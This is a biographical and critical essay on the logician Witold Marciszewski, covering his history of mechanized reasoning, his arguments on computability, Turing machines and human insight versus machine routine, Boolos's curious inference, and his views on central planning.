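Marciszewski had been writing about argument for general readers since the 1960s. *The Art of Discussing* was published in 1969 and 1971, and expanded editions followed in 1994 and 1996. *A Guide for the Undecided* (1974), an introduction to decision theory, was much in demand, according to Trzęsicki. Marciszewski followed it with a book on discussion in teaching (1976). He also wrote an introduction to his translation of Ryle's *The Concept of Mind*, but by 1994 his views were far from those in the book. Trzęsicki associates Ryle with behaviourism, and Marciszewski now rejected the behaviourist idea that thinking is silent speech. He argued that computers have internal states and draw inferences in them, so there was no good reason to deny such states to animals and people.

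Polish researchers on argumentation count him, with Teresa Hołówka, Wojciech Suchoń and Marek Tokarz, among the first in Poland to study what gives an argument its force. They cite two of his books from 1994, *Logic from a Rhetorical Point of View* and a Polish textbook, *The Art of Reasoning in the Light of Logic*. In *Introduction*, Budzynska and Koszowy (2014) name him as one of ten experts invited to a Warsaw workshop in October 2013, where scholars discussed a programme for a "Polish School of Argumentation". He co-wrote the resulting manifesto with 54 others, so this recognition comes from a movement to which he belongs.

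### From medieval logic to theorem provers

*Mechanization of Reasoning in a Historical Perspective* (1995) is about how logicians came to use machines for deduction. According to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Marciszewski wrote the introductory chapter and the next three, which run from the Middle Ages to the eighteenth century. Roman Murawski, a historian of mathematics, wrote the three on the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Their online summary of the book, *Mechanization of Reasoning*, divides this history at three turning points.

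Formalization came first, beginning in the Middle Ages. Written symbols are physical objects, so a machine can handle them.

Algebra was the next step. Leibniz began to apply it to logic, and George Boole established its use there in the nineteenth century. If *ab* stands for the things that are both *a* and *b*, then "all *a* are *b*" becomes the equation *a* = *ab*. If all *a* are *b* and all *b* are *c*, then *a* = *ab* and *b* = *bc*. Anyone who can substitute equals for equals can then carry out the syllogism: *a* = *ab* = *a*(*bc*) = (*ab*)*c* = *ac*, which means that all *a* are *c*.

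In the twentieth century Thoralf Skolem, David Hilbert, Gerhard Gentzen and others found ways to eliminate the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". "For every *y* there is an *x* that moves *y*" becomes M(*f*(*y*), *y*), where *f*(*y*) is something that moves *y* and may differ for each *y*. To prove a formula, a program can negate it, rewrite the negation this way and substitute particular terms for *y* until it finds a contradiction. If the formula is valid, a systematic search will eventually find one. If it is not, the search may never end, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every formula, whether it is valid. Murawski's last chapter starts from their results and covers proof-search programs from the first ones in the 1950s onwards.

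Marciszewski disputes the idea that Ramon Llull, a medieval Majorcan thinker who generated statements by combining basic concepts, was a forerunner of computer science. He objects that Llull had no formal method for checking whether a syllogism is valid. In a detailed review, Peckhaus (1997) found this convincing about deduction but too critical of Llull's combinations. Leibniz wrote in 1666 that his own art of combinations elaborated ideas from Llull, and in a letter of 1696 he credited Llull with bringing him to the subject.

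Peckhaus had a more general worry about how Marciszewski and Murawski chose their material, which was based on their expectation that logic would move into cognitive science. He noted that they left out fuzzy logic and Kurt Gödel's way of coding formulas as numbers, and remarked that a different forecast would have produced a different history. He also complained that they did not always acknowledge their sources, especially in passages on the logicians Jevons and Venn that closely follow a book by Martin Gardner.

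Peckhaus thought the book treated resemblance as influence when it traced nineteenth-century English logic back to Leibniz and his German successors, since he knew of no evidence for close connections. Selecting the ancestors of a technique is reasonable if the two are kept separate. Marciszewski himself had written in 1994 that Leibniz's logical algebra remained unknown until the end of the nineteenth century and that Boole had arrived at his independently. Peckhaus nevertheless judged the book "provocative and fruitful".

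In his introductory chapter, Marciszewski returns to reasoning without words. He distinguishes reasoning that works on a text, like a proof checker's, from reasoning that works on a mental model of the objects, as Sultan's seems to have done. He then asks which built-in concepts a machine would need to match human intelligence in the second kind of reasoning.

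## How did he come to write about artificial intelligence and computability?

### Leibniz and the machine

Marciszewski came to artificial intelligence through Leibniz. According to Trzęsicki, the old question of whether anyone could formalize the proofs of God's existence led him to algorithms, and later to computers and Leibniz. Leibniz's proof from motion appeared in *De arte combinatoria* (1666), which also contains the idea of reducing reasoning to calculation, as Krajewski points out in *Czy Gödel unicestwił marzenie Leibniza?* (2016).

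As a student, Marciszewski had expected a person to carry out the steps of a proof. In the 1980s, with Leibniz in mind, he wanted a machine to do it. Trzęsicki traces both Marciszewski's support for Mizar and his history of mechanized reasoning to this change. Leibniz had built a calculator that could multiply and divide. On his website, *Strony filozoficzne Witolda Marciszewskiego*, Marciszewski recounts that Leibniz thought of commemorating it with a medal with the motto "Superior to Man".

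In *Co sądziłby Leibniz o sztucznej inteligencji gdyby znał Cantora i Turinga* ("What Leibniz would think of artificial intelligence if he knew Cantor and Turing"), Marciszewski suggests that the essay could be called a tale of two Leibnizes. One accepted the view that philosophers now call strong AI. The other opposed it and believed that the universe has infinite content, which no finite algorithm could match.

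Marciszewski's own doubt about algorithms went back to a study of Pascal he published in 1980. Algorithms derive consequences from axioms, but he credited Pascal with seeing that they are useless for obtaining truths as obvious as the axioms of arithmetic and geometry. Most of his later writing about machines returns to this point.

In 1996 he initiated a project, "Research on Natural and Artificial Intelligence by Means of Automated Reasoning", which ran from 1997 to 1999 with him as its first principal investigator. The State Committee for Scientific Research funded it through its section for electronics and computer science. *Sztuczna inteligencja* (Artificial Intelligence), which he lists among his popular works, came out in Kraków in 1998.

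### A second origin of logic

The project also produced *The Two Origins of Modern Logic 1879, 1936*, a paper first given as a lecture in Bremen in 1999 and published in 2001. Historians usually date modern logic from 1879, when Gottlob Frege published its first axiomatic system. Marciszewski argues that it began a second time in 1936, and complains that some histories leave this out. Bocheński's mentions Alonzo Church only as a historian of logic, and neither Bocheński's nor Kotarbiński's mentions Alan Turing.

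Frege and his successors hoped that, with a good enough symbolic language, every question that pure thought can settle could be answered by derivation. David Hilbert gave this hope a precise form in 1928 by asking for an algorithm that determines whether any given formula of first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some" applied to individual things, is valid. If a theory has finitely many axioms, they can be joined with "and" into a single sentence A. A sentence B then follows from the axioms exactly when A → B is valid, so Hilbert's algorithm would have settled whether B is a theorem of the theory.

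To show that no such algorithm exists, Turing first had to say exactly what an algorithm is. His Turing machine is a mathematical model of a device that follows an algorithm. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule fixes what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next when it reads a given symbol in a given internal state. A machine that adds one to a row of strokes needs only two rules. On a stroke it moves right, and on a blank it writes a stroke and stops. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose table is written on its tape.

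A function is uncomputable if no Turing machine can calculate it. The standard example is the halting function, which has the value 1 if a program eventually stops on a given input and 0 if it runs forever. Suppose a machine H could calculate this function. We could then build a machine D that takes a program's description and uses H to determine whether the program stops when given that description as input. D runs forever if H gives 1 and stops if H gives 0. Given its own description, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Numbers can also be uncomputable, such as the one whose *n*th binary digit is 1 if the *n*th program stops and 0 if it does not.

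Marciszewski treats 1936 as a symbol for the years from 1931 to 1943. The choice is reasonable, since Church, Stephen Kleene and Emil Post also published definitions of computability that year. He values Turing's definition most because it allows computers to be compared with brains. He writes that logicians had, for the first time, concepts that were abstract enough for mathematics and also raised questions about the physical world.

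One such question is whether a Turing machine could simulate every natural process completely, given enough time. Marciszewski calls the affirmative answer the finitist conjecture and takes no side, but he poses a challenge to its supporters. A machine that calculates how an apple falls needs someone to translate the falling apple into Newton's formula. If a second machine does the translating, someone has to program that one, and so on. At present people do this work, and he remarks that evolution has, so to speak, programmed them for it. That remark weakens his challenge, because if the chain can end in evolution, which nobody programmed, it might also end in a machine that learns to encode what its sensors pick up.

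### The argument of 2003

Two years later he applied the question to the brain. His own summary of the 2003 paper, in Trzęsicki's list, allows a reconstruction in five steps:

1. The question of whether mental processes are computable comes down to a question about brain processes. (He presents this as a simplification.)
2. The brain is part of nature, so its processes follow natural laws.
3. If the brain is a Turing machine, all its processes follow computable laws.
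4. Physics has not shown that nature, including its most complex systems, follows only computable laws.
5. So nobody may yet assert that the brain is a Turing machine.

Marciszewski holds that the state of physics permits different philosophical hypotheses, all equally legitimate, and he does not conclude that the brain does anything uncomputable. He grants that people do some things by algorithm, but says only that it does not follow that they do everything that way. His example of a possible exception is the discovery of the axioms of arithmetic.

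The fourth premise is hard to deny. Paweł Stacewicz, a philosopher at Warsaw University of Technology who often works with Marciszewski, reviews the physics in Studia Semiotyczne's *Prawda, odniesienie i rozstrzygalność w matematyce* (2018). Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a three-dimensional wave that can reach states expressible only with uncomputable numbers. But no finite series of tests could prove such a theory. Instruments also have finite precision, so a measurement would replace the uncomputable number with a computable approximation. In the English version, Stacewicz (2019) calls the physical arguments for the infinite quantities that such computing needs "not definitive".

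The same point about precision limits the argument. Nature might contain uncomputable quantities that make no difference to thinking, if nerve cells respond only to rough values. A defender of the Turing-machine view would then need a proof only about brains, not about the rest of physics. Scientists also adopt many hypotheses without proof. Under Marciszewski's argument, they can adopt the Turing-machine view in the same way, as long as they don't present it as established.

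### A worldview and a blog

In 2011 Marciszewski and Stacewicz published *Umysł – Komputer – Świat* (Mind – Computer – World). It develops the informational worldview (*światopogląd informatyczny*), a philosophy of mind, nature and society based on information and computing. The eighteenth chapter, *Moc obliczeniowa a cyfrowo-analogowy dualizm*, is again about simulation, specifically whether one giant digital machine could simulate the universe down to the smallest detail or would need the help of an analogue machine, which works with continuous quantities instead of separate digits.

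The two authors continued the discussion on a blog they started that same year. They named it Cafe Aleph, after the mathematical symbol for the sizes of infinite sets. Since 2015 it has also served a seminar in the philosophy of science at Stacewicz's university. In *Internetowe szaty filozofii epoki informatycznej*, Polak, Trombik and Krzanowski (2021) reviewed the blog as if it were a book. They counted 167 discussions and 1,341 comments by 2 February 2021, and reported more than 50,000 visitors in the previous year.

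The reviewers found that some comments showed excellent knowledge of the subject while others added almost nothing, and they worried that a newcomer could not easily tell them apart. They still judged the blog a success, particularly in getting engineers to discuss philosophy. Polak has written for Cafe Aleph himself, so the praise comes partly from a contributor.

### Insight and routine

In *Does Science Progress Towards Ever Higher Solvability* (2018), Marciszewski defends "balanced mentalism" against "extreme mechanism". By mechanism he means the view that the mind is the brain and that the brain is equivalent to a universal Turing machine. He maintains that people can find more solutions than such a machine can, a question the 2003 paper left open.

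His main thesis is that science advances by feedback between insight and routine. Someone forms a new concept, others turn it into rules that anybody can follow, and the rules free people to see new problems and form more concepts. Marciszewski's example is the number zero, which Indian mathematicians introduced more than a thousand years ago and which made positional notation possible. That notation led to the algorithms for adding and multiplying that schoolchildren learn, and eventually to the binary arithmetic of computers.

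The logical side comes from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which applies to any consistent theory T that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms an algorithm can list. Gödel constructed a sentence G that is true exactly if T does not prove it. If T proved G, it would also prove the negation of G and so be inconsistent. T therefore does not prove G, so G is true. Mathematicians who trust T can add G as an axiom, but the stronger theory has an unprovable sentence of its own, and the same happens after every further addition. Marciszewski prefers to call this a frontier of solvability, like the frontier of the American settlers, because people can push it outwards.

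In a 1939 work, Turing studied such sequences of ever stronger systems and introduced the oracle, a hypothetical source of answers that no Turing machine could compute, such as whether a given program will stop. Turing said only that the oracle could not be a machine. In *The progress of science from a computational point of view*, Marciszewski calls it the "technical counterpart" of mathematical intuition.

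The comparison is loose, because an oracle for halting is right about every program, while mathematicians make mistakes. Marciszewski admits that an oracle can do more than any human. In *The Computational and Pragmatic Approach to the Dynamics of Science*, Marciszewski (2020) therefore distinguishes two sorts of intuition. Innate intuition is highly reliable, and he conjectures that it rests on brain circuits that work like the logic gates in a computer. Only the second sort, inventive intuition, plays the part of the oracle. It produces new concepts and can fail, so scientists have to test its results by using them to solve problems.

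Routine work can also prompt insight. Gödel sketched a formal version of Anselm's argument that a most perfect being must exist, and logicians later made it precise enough for computers to process. Reaching the conclusion required debatable systems of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. In Marciszewski's view, this obliges people to reconsider the intuitions behind those systems. He had started out in 1950 with a similar exercise.

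### Boolos's curious inference

New axioms can also make old proofs shorter. Gödel announced in 1936 that moving to a logic of the next higher order shortens infinitely many existing proofs by an extraordinary amount. First-order logic generalizes only over individuals, such as numbers, and second-order logic also generalizes over sets of them. In 1987 the American logician George Boolos found a striking example. It has five premises about the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on:

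- *f*(*n*, 1) = 2
- *f*(1, *x* + 1) = *f*(1, *x*) + 2
- *f*(*n* + 1, *x* + 1) = *f*(*n*, *f*(*n* + 1, *x*))
- The number 1 has the property D.
- If *x* has D, then *x* + 1 has D.

The conclusion that *f*(5, 5) has D seems obvious, since whenever a number has D, so does the next. But *f* grows very fast. *f*(1, *x*) is twice *x*, *f*(2, *x*) is 2 to the power *x*, and *f*(3, *x*) is a tower of *x* twos, each the exponent of the one below. *f*(3, 4) is 65,536, and *f*(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos.

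A first-order proof has to reach *f*(5, 5) more or less one number at a time. *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025) reports Boolos's result that any such proof, in a standard system, contains at least *f*(4, 4) symbols. In his essay in Studia Semiotyczne, Marciszewski puts the figure at more than 10<sup>86</sup>, roughly his estimate of the number of particles in the visible universe. This is true but greatly understates the length, since a tower of just five twos already has 19,729 digits.

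The second-order proof takes a page or two. It defines N as the smallest set that contains 1 and, for every number in it, the next number. Two inductions, one inside the other, show that applying *f* to members of N always gives a member of N. Since 5 belongs to N, so does *f*(5, 5). Everything in N has D, because 1 has D and, whenever a number has D, so does the next. The proof therefore shows that *f*(5, 5) has D without going through the numbers below it one by one.

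Marciszewski concludes that attempts to mechanize proofs with first-order logic alone are bound to fail, but his own evidence suggests a narrower conclusion. He cites a 2007 paper from *Studies in Logic, Grammar and Rhetoric* in which Christoph Benzmüller and Chad Brown formalized the inference in both Mizar and a higher-order system, and each version took about fifty pages. Mizar's set theory is itself a first-order theory, and its axioms provide the sets that the short proof needs. The proof is therefore shorter because the concept of a set is available, whichever logic supplies it. This explanation fits his thesis about new concepts better than his own conclusion does.

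### Can a machine adopt a new axiom?

The obvious objection is that a machine could extend its own axioms. Gödel's method for constructing G is an algorithm, so a program can write G down, add it to T and repeat the process. Marciszewski concedes a similar point, that a simple finite rule produces the axioms for arithmetic of each higher order.

He replies first that even if a program adds axioms by a fixed rule, an algorithm can still produce the full list. If that list is consistent, Gödel's theorem applies to it, and some truth can't be proved from it. His second reply is that Gödel thought set theory was different from arithmetic, because apparently no finite rule could yield all its axioms. Each major extension would need a new insight, and Gödel hoped that one such insight would some day settle the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the possible sizes of infinite sets.

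The first reply is correct about fixed rules, but it separates people from machines only if people can go on forever without following such a rule. Nobody has shown this, and Marciszewski notes that Turing did not claim it. Marciszewski's own later work raises a difficulty for the second reply. If mathematicians justify a new axiom by the problems it solves, as he argued in 2020, it makes no difference whether a person or a program proposed it.

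Boolos's inference illustrates how the human share can shrink. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022), Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues gave it to automatic provers for higher-order logic. People had to supply suitable shorthand notations, and the programs then found the necessary lemmas and a short proof. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) reports that provers can now finish in milliseconds if a person supplies a single definition, of what makes a property "inductive". That definition is the sort of thing Marciszewski means by an insight.

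He also offers a direct example of a problem that people can solve and machines cannot:

∀*x*∃*y* (*y* > *x*) → ∃*y*∀*x* (*y* > *x*)

This is the faulty step that threatened his early argument from motion. A standard procedure for testing whether the formula is a logical truth gets stuck in a loop. A person can see that the loop will never end and conclude that the formula is not a logical truth, but Marciszewski believes that no Turing machine could do this. However, a program that also looks for small counterexamples soon finds one with two objects, each related to the other and neither to itself. Undecidability means that no single algorithm can decide every formula, but for each formula, there is a machine that can decide it.

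The computer-checked proofs that AI systems found in 2026 count against part of his position. He wrote in 2018 that a machine would need "unimaginably sophisticated software" and a vast library of formalized mathematics to produce or check a proof like Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Machines have since solved problems that had defeated mathematicians, so the ability to find a difficult proof no longer distinguishes human insight from mechanical routine. The results do not affect Gödel's theorem, because a checked proof uses only the axioms that its checker accepts. A machine that proposed a new axiom which mathematicians came to accept would test the thesis more directly. The feedback could continue with machines in both roles, but it would then no longer be an argument for mentalism.

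### Planning and markets

Marciszewski applied the same ideas to politics. In a 1993 essay he argued that socialist economies collapsed mainly because central planning processed information badly. From about 2002 he linked this to Friedrich Hayek's view that no algorithm can replace reasoning about society, and he came to regard the free market as an information-processing system. His *Pojęcie mocy obliczeniowej w zastosowaniu do struktur społecznych* extends the concept of computing power to social structures, which he treats as highly complex systems.

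Turing's theorem does not by itself refute central planning. An economy with finitely many goods and factories has finitely many possible plans, so a machine could in principle compare them all. The difficulty is getting enough time and data. Three hundred yes-or-no decisions allow more than 10<sup>90</sup> combinations, although planners have better methods than trying each one. The title of another essay, *Nierozstrzygalność i algorytmiczna niedostępność w naukach społecznych*, distinguishes undecidability from "algorithmic inaccessibility". The case against planning depends mostly on the second, and on Hayek's point that much of the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who never report it to a planner.
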